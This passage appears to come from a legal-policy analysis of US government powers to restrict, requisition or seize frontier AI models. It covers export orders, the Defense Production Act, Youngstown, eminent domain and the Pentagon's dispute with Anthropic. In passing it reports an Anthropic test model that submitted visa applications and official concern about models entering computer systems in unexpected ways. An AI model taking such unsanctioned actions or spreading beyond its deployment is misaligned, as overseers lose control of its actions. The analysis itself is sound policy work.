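The legal protections against an export order are weak. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the statutory right to judicial review, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The Act also has no compensation provision like section 183 of the patent law. Anthropic could have argued that the order was a taking under the Fifth Amendment, but it would probably have lost because it kept both models, could still sell its others, and faced only a short interruption.

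The order was a claim of restriction, the third of the five claims. It did not require Anthropic to hand over its weights or keep quiet about its models, and it gave the government no title to them.

The exemption of 26 June made the government's control more selective. Officials could decide who benefited from Mythos by approving some organisations and not others, while Anthropic continued to own and run it. The company's later promises of early access and computing power partly provided for disclosure and state use, but it made them by agreement.

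### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models. The most capable, Sol, had improved most in cybersecurity. OpenAI had planned to release the models to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners and gave officials their names. The government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

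OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users. The company said it was cooperating because it expected this to be the quickest way to a broad release, and that it hoped to develop a "repeatable process" with the administration. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had given OpenAI its approval.

Adam Conner draws on both episodes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. But he objects that officials now decide which models may go on sale, when, and to whom, without public rules or authority from Congress. They could, for instance, secretly let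 one political party's national committee use a new model before an election and exclude the other's. He wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the GPT-5.6 launch. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best model off the market, and it released GPT-5.6 only after officials agreed. It is harder to know whether this has become a permanent system, because the rules are not public. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

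The secrecy also affects competition between developers. In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the large companies had read it, while officials had mostly left out open-source developers. A small company preparing a capable model might therefore not know whether the government expected to see it before release.

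The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that remained unclear, such as which models it covers and whether a participating developer may also share its model with foreign governments. The White House had apparently not published the framework by early December.

By then the administration had reached a separate accord with six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, on how they would supervise themselves. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Democrats, who won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, have promised to investigate AI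 companies, and their committees could demand to see the framework (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

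## Powers that could transfer control of an AI model

The June export order kept Anthropic's models from customers for 18 days, but it gave the government no copy of the weights and no say in how the models behaved. To get either, the government would need a power to use or seize the models. Officials and commentators usually cite the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War.

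### Priority orders, allocation and information demands

Title I of the Act lets the President make a company accept a federal contract and perform it before its other work, if he considers this necessary or appropriate for national defence. If a bank had booked 5,000 of a developer's chips for March and the Air Force needed them, a priority order would put the Air Force first. The bank would have to wait and could not sue the developer for the delay, because the Act protects companies that break other contracts to comply. The Air Force would still pay for the computing time.

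The Act excludes contracts of employment from this power, so an order binds the company but cannot force a researcher to do the work. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a large developer, but the government can also ask a court for an injunction, and executives who defied the injunction would risk being held in contempt.

The President may also allocate materials, services and facilities among users, on conditions he sets. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. The President could use it to reserve part of the nation's data-centre capacity for government AI work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national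 defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for control over the general distribution of a material in that market, so a single priority order probably does not need them.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the Act or study the country's industrial capacity. In October 2023 President Biden relied on the Act when he ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs, safety test results, and who held the model weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the statutory power remained. An inspection could show officials that a model exists and what it can do, but it would not entitle them to keep or run a copy.

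Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and most recently let it lapse in October and November 2025. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee, moved the next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap funding bill containing the draft became law on 2 September. The Act seems to have stayed in force, because on 22 October Trump said he would invoke it to put $150 million into petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

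In early December, the power to issue new priority orders was days from expiring. A lapse would not release companies from orders they already had. The law firm Haynes Boone thinks agencies could arguably still issue new orders under existing long-term contracts that carry a priority rating. A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service found that nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August.

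### Whether an order could change a model

A priority order works best when the government wants something the company already sells. It is less clear whether such an order could make a developer supply a model on terms the developer refuses, or build a version without the usual safeguards.

The Commerce Department's regulations give a developer two objections to a priority order. A supplier may reject the order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment" or if it does not supply the item ordered. A developer that forbids every customer to use its model for mass surveillance could call that ban a regular term of sale. The government could reply that the phrase covers price and delivery, and that a supplier cannot choose which military operations its product serves. Nobody has tested either reading on software.

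Retraining a model so that it stops refusing certain requests looks more like an order for a new product, which the second objection covers. But Commerce can direct a company to accept an order that the regulations would otherwise let it reject, and the statute's only test is whether the company is capable of doing the work. A developer is plainly capable of retraining its own model. The developer might then argue that the government was compelling speech by making it produce answers it had chosen not to give.

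The best-known modern use of the Defense Production Act leaves unclear whether the government can force a company to change its product. In March 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the company had never made. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer, so the order changed its priorities more than its products. No comparable company seems to have had to redesign a product against its will. The government could therefore probably get access to a model already on sale, at least while the Act is in force, but its claim to a changed model is much weaker.

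### The requisition power and the steel mills

Title II of the original Act went further. It let the President requisition equipment, materials and the facilities needed to make them if the need was immediate, no other source would do, and he had exhausted every other way of getting them on fair terms. The government had to pay just compensation. Title II would have been a useful starting point for seizing a data centre, but Congress let it expire in 1953. The Conference Board, a business research group, notes that several of the Act's original sections ended quickly.

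President Truman had such a power but chose not to use it when he seized most of the country's steel mills. On 8 April 1952, hours before a planned steelworkers' strike, he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over and run the mills to keep troops in Korea supplied. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

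Justice Black, writing for the Court, held that the President's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes did allow seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. Its lawyers called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and rejected it. Black also rejected the argument that a commander-in-chief could take over factories at home because an army abroad needed their output.

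Lawyers now rely mainly on Justice Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a President's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an act, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the President acted against its will. A President who seized an AI company by executive order would have to explain why his power was not at its weakest, given that Congress had decided to let the requisition power lapse. He could argue that Congress had only been silent when it let the power expire. But even a real emergency would not by itself give him the missing authority.

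Congress could authorize the government to take control of an AI model. In June 1943 it passed the War Labor Disputes Act, which let the President take over plants and mines where labour trouble threatened war production. The government had to return each one within 60 days of restoring normal output. A similar law for AI would need to specify who may declare a model dangerous or essential enough to take, and how long the government could keep it. It would also need to cover things Congress did not have to consider in 1943, such as copies of the weights on a cloud provider's machines, unwritten training methods, and the right to train a successor.

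Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the two statutes that Black mentioned, is still in force. It lets the President order articles or materials whose purchase Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, or for the Energy Department. If the supplier refuses, the President may take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and operate it, paying fair compensation. Of the powers still in force, this comes closest to allowing the President to seize a data centre. It fits an AI company poorly, because a general-purpose model is not a product for the armed forces alone and may not be an "article" at all. It would fit a special military version better.

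### What operating command meant in 1943

If the government took over an AI company, it would probably need the same people to run it. The coal seizures of the Second World War show how that can work. On 1 May 1943, with the miners about to strike, President Roosevelt ordered his Interior Secretary to take possession of the mines. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court described how officials made the managers of one small company agree to run its mine as agents of the government. The officials also had the American flag flown there, put up signs reading "United States Property!" and appealed to the miners to dig coal as a public duty.

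The government held the Pewee mine until October. It later argued that its possession had been only symbolic and that it owed nothing. The Court disagreed and upheld an award of $2,241.46, the cost of wage increases the company had made on the recommendation of the government's War Labor Board. The company did not recover its other losses for the period, most of which it would have suffered anyway.

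The managers and miners at Pewee did much the same work in May as in April, but the government now had final authority over decisions, and it used that authority on pay. At an AI company, the equivalent might be deciding what to train next, who could use the model and which safeguards to keep. Interior Department officials could tell whether the mine was producing coal, but an official in charge of an AI company would have more trouble judging whether its researchers were doing their best work or quietly holding back.

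Managers also have to be willing to act as the government's agents. When Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to recognise a seizure in April 1944, two soldiers carried him out of the building. Removing an uncooperative manager worked well enough at a mail-order business, but it is less promising at a company whose value lies in what 50 researchers know, because even the 1943 Act, which made it a crime to organise a strike at a seized plant, left individual workers free to quit.

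### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is much easier to trigger than a seizure law. The President alone can declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution.

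The Act applies only where there is a foreign interest. It would let the President stop a developer from selling its weights to a foreign government, or freeze a hostile state's shares in the company. It is harder to apply to a model that belongs to an American company. Officials might cite the company's foreign investors as the foreign interest, but shareholders do not own a company's assets, and the Treasury normally treats a company as blocked only if sanctioned persons own at least half of it. The statutory protection for "informational materials", which Legion raised in its lawsuit over the June order, would be another obstacle.

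Emergency economic powers mostly freeze property without transferring title. A 2001 amendment lets the President confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has come under foreign attack, and only from foreigners he finds to have taken part. The Trading with the Enemy Act gives broader powers over foreign-owned property in a declared war. For an American developer's model, emergency economic powers therefore amount to restriction, the third claim.

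### Eminent domain

Eminent domain is the state's general power to take private property for public use in return for just compensation. It transfers title and doesn't require an emergency. Courts interpret public use broadly, so national defence would easily qualify. But an agency needs authority from Congress to use this power, and the general federal statutes cover land. Under a 1931 law, the government can get title to land almost at once by filing a declaration in court and depositing its estimate of the price. An agency with the right authority could acquire a data centre's site and building that way, but it would have no similar procedure for the model's weights.

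The Constitution does not limit eminent domain to land. When the Oakland Raiders announced a move to Los Angeles, the city tried to condemn the football team, and in 1982 California's Supreme Court held that a city could take intangible property such as a franchise. Oakland eventually lost because its action would have interfered with interstate commerce. Congress would not have that problem because it has the power to regulate interstate commerce.

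Owners can sometimes move property out of a government's reach before it can act. In March 1984 the Baltimore Colts left for Indianapolis by lorry overnight, as Maryland's legislature was preparing to let Baltimore take the team by eminent domain, and a federal court later held that the city had acted too late. A developer could move its model's weights even faster. A federal law would still reach weights moved within the United States, but it might not reach weights copied to a foreign data centre while Congress debated.

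### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tried to change the terms on which it used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

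On 26 February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove these safeguards. It had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as essential and the other as a danger. The department could have answered that Anthropic's conditions were the danger, and that an order removing them would leave a model it could rely on. It applied the supply-chain label but did not use the Act, so no court has had to decide whether the Act applies to a model's safeguards.

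Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and made the formal determination on 3 March. He used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

- Under a military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, Anthropic won. In August a federal judge in San Francisco held that the law required a bad motive on the supplier's part, which Anthropic did not have, and that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.
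- Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, Anthropic lost. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Rao joined it, and Judge Henderson dissented.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. As evidence, they cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and the company's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms. The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during combat. The majority held that the 2018 Act does not require malice, but Henderson disagreed.

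The judges also gave weight to Anthropic's continuing influence over its model. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. The same is true of every AI developer that maintains its product. If the reasoning stands, an agency could find a similar risk in any model whose developer reserves the right to refuse requests.

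The department's worry about reliability is a good reason to buy another company's model, but a weaker reason to stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Seventeen former national security officials told the court on 20 October that the reasons had come after the decision, pointing to the four days between Hegseth's announcement and his formal finding. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos, which suggests that it still valued Anthropic's technology. The officials include senior members of Democratic administrations, and the timing supports their claim but doesn't prove it, since an official can announce a justified decision too early.

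In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No later step had been reported by early December.

The designation is not one of the five claims, because the government took nothing and only declined to buy from Anthropic, directly or through its contractors. It still penalized Anthropic for refusing, but it did not get the Pentagon a version of Claude without the two conditions.

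### Emil Michael and the Super Intelligence Force

The government can also use export controls to pressure a company. In October Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, said in an interview that the administration would use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). The June order had made this threat credible by showing that Commerce could take a model off the market in an evening. But Michael's wording could help a company in court, because an export restriction imposed to punish a developer for not cooperating would be harder to defend than one based on a specific risk abroad.

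Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's summary of Trump's announcement, the force is meant to coordinate the federal government's work so that the United States keeps its lead. It adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

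The force appears to have no power of its own to give companies orders. Its members can act through the agencies they run, and so far it has mostly asked for information. Michael is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models but, according to the White House, did not discuss new laws or rules.

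The Justice Department set up a separate task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review, it coordinates criminal and civil cases involving advanced AI, recommends enforcement priorities and acts as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. This puts prosecutors in closer contact with the officials who receive companies' reports. A developer may consider this when deciding how much to disclose through Michael's reporting system.

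At the meeting with the accord's six signatories on 3 December, officials set a further deadline, giving the companies until the end of the month to announce a process for making sure that their models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The accord is voluntary. The White House repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported. The government had evidently learned of these discoveries and assessed them, apparently without using any of the compulsory powers in this section.

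### What company leaders say about nationalisation

Some technology executives expect the government to go further. Futurism collected several of their remarks in March 2026, during the first weeks of the Anthropic dispute. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told technology investors that if Silicon Valley took away everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, nationalisation would follow. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, called this a "good point". Karp had a commercial as well as a political interest in saying this, because Palantir sells to the military.

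Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more sympathetic to the idea. He said he had long thought "it might be better" if the government built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, though this did not seem very likely on the current course. On the podcast *Hard Fork*, Kevin Roose worried that the Anthropic dispute was a rehearsal for nationalisation. His co-host Casey Newton did not think Altman wanted nationalisation, at least for now.

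None of these speakers explained what they meant by the word. The government could take title to the whole company, which would need an act of Congress. It could take command for a limited time, as it did with the coal mines. Or it could buy shares, as it did in August 2025 when it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel by agreement. Buying shares is the only option that can be done with the owner's consent and without a seizure law, but a 10% stake would not give officials the weights or a veto over the next training run. Karp and Altman may also be describing different motives, since Karp predicts a backlash while Altman wonders whether a private company should be doing the work at all.

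### A worked case

Suppose that in January a developer finishes a model that can do nearly all of its own research. It proposes experiments, writes the code for them, runs them and trains its successor. Twelve people know about it. The developer paid for everything itself, has filed no patents and does not sell the model. Half of the computing runs on the developer's own chips and half on a cloud provider's. The table assumes that Congress has kept the Defense Production Act in force.

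| Moment | Power that applies | Weights | Hardware | Staff | Title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the state knows | A general survey of developers | None | None | None | None |
| After it learns | Inspection and sworn testimony; an export order | Knowledge of them, no copy | Knowledge of where it is | Testimony; foreign staff may lose access | None |
| After an order to supply | Priority order; allocation of computing | Use of the model, perhaps a copy | Reserved computing time | Whoever the company assigns and who agrees | None |
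| After a refusal | Court injunction; possibly the 1948 Act; a new law | Files on the premises, perhaps encrypted | Possession, if a seizure law applies | Whoever stays | Only under a new law |

Before the state knows of the discovery, neither secrecy law applies, and no federal law makes the company report it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which might give officials a hint of the discovery. The best federal tool would be a survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, in which officials could ask every large developer how much of its research is now done by its models. A false answer would be a crime, but officials would first have to think of the question. Meanwhile the company keeps training, and by March the January model may be two generations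 old.

The government might learn of the discovery from an employee, the cloud provider or one of the outside auditors that the accord's signatories agreed to hire. Officials could take testimony and inspect records within days or weeks, and Commerce could send an export letter in an afternoon. The letter would do little against a model with no customers, but it could lock foreign researchers out of the project, which could slow the work if they are important to it. The company would still have good options. It could offer the government supervised access in return for a contract, or publish an account of the discovery and seek public support. It could also make more copies of the weights and keep improving the model. If it destroyed records after officials demanded them, it would risk an obstruction charge.

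**After an order.** The company might be able to reject a priority order, which seems the natural next step, because it fits an exception in Commerce's regulations almost perfectly. A supplier may reject an order for something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. Commerce could override the exception, but the company might then let government staff use the model on its own machines and argue that this satisfied the order. Even if officials obtained a copy, they would have only the model that the order described, while the company kept its successor and the people who understood both. The government could also reserve computing time. That might matter more, because the company's research depends on running many experiments and slows with every chip it gives up.

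If the company refused, the lawful course would be to ask a court for an injunction. This could produce a result in days, but the company would get a hearing on all its objections. Section 18 might let the President take over the premises if he had placed a suitable order for the armed forces. He would get the machines and the weights, but he could use the weights only if somebody supplied the encryption keys. The cloud provider's half would need a separate order. Researchers could resign the same day and, unless a valid contract or secrecy rule stopped them, join another company.

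A President might also seize the company without authority and leave it to sue. Under *Youngstown* the company should win, though perhaps not soon enough. Truman's government held the steel mills for most of eight weeks, but when it returned them, the owners recovered what they had lost. Officials who held an AI company for eight weeks could copy the weights and study the training records. A judge could order them to delete the files, but they would still remember what they had read, and a government laboratory could already have used the January model for eight weeks to help build its own.

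### What just compensation might mean

Compensation for a taking is normally fair market value, the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. Suppose investors valued this company at $1 trillion in December, before the secret model existed. If Congress took the whole company, its shareholders would ask for much more, because the December valuation didn't include the discovery. The government would reply that any larger figure was a guess about a product with no sales. Inventors under secrecy orders lost their claims on this point, although a developer could at least show a court what its model does.

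The government's own need for the model would not raise the price it had to pay. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), which concerned a tugboat requisitioned in wartime, the Supreme Court refused to count the value added by the government's special demand for such boats. If the model were worth an extra trillion dollars mainly because the Pentagon wanted it, the owners might not be paid for that part.

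A temporary takeover would cost the government less than a permanent one, but more than rent on the data centres. When the Army took over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, the company had to suspend its ordinary business because it had no other way to serve its customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the value of its customer routes as well as rent. A developer whose customers moved to a rival during a year of government control could make a similar claim.

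Compensation is hardest to calculate when the state takes a copy of the model. A court might base it on a hypothetical licence fee, as courts do for patents. An illustrative fee of 2% of the company's value would be $20 billion. If the copy leaked and rivals could train on it, the loss could be many times larger.

The government could draw on the Defense Production Act's fund to pay compensation, but Congress has capped the unspent balance that the fund can carry from year to year at $750 million, less than a tenth of 1% of $1 trillion. The Treasury can pay court judgments from a standing appropriation, so a President might seize property first and pay for it later. But Black noted in *Youngstown* that owners might not be able to recover compensation for property that officials had taken unlawfully, which was one reason for the Court to intervene before any damage was done. A company facing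 an unauthorised seizure would therefore have good reason to seek an injunction at once instead of waiting to be paid.
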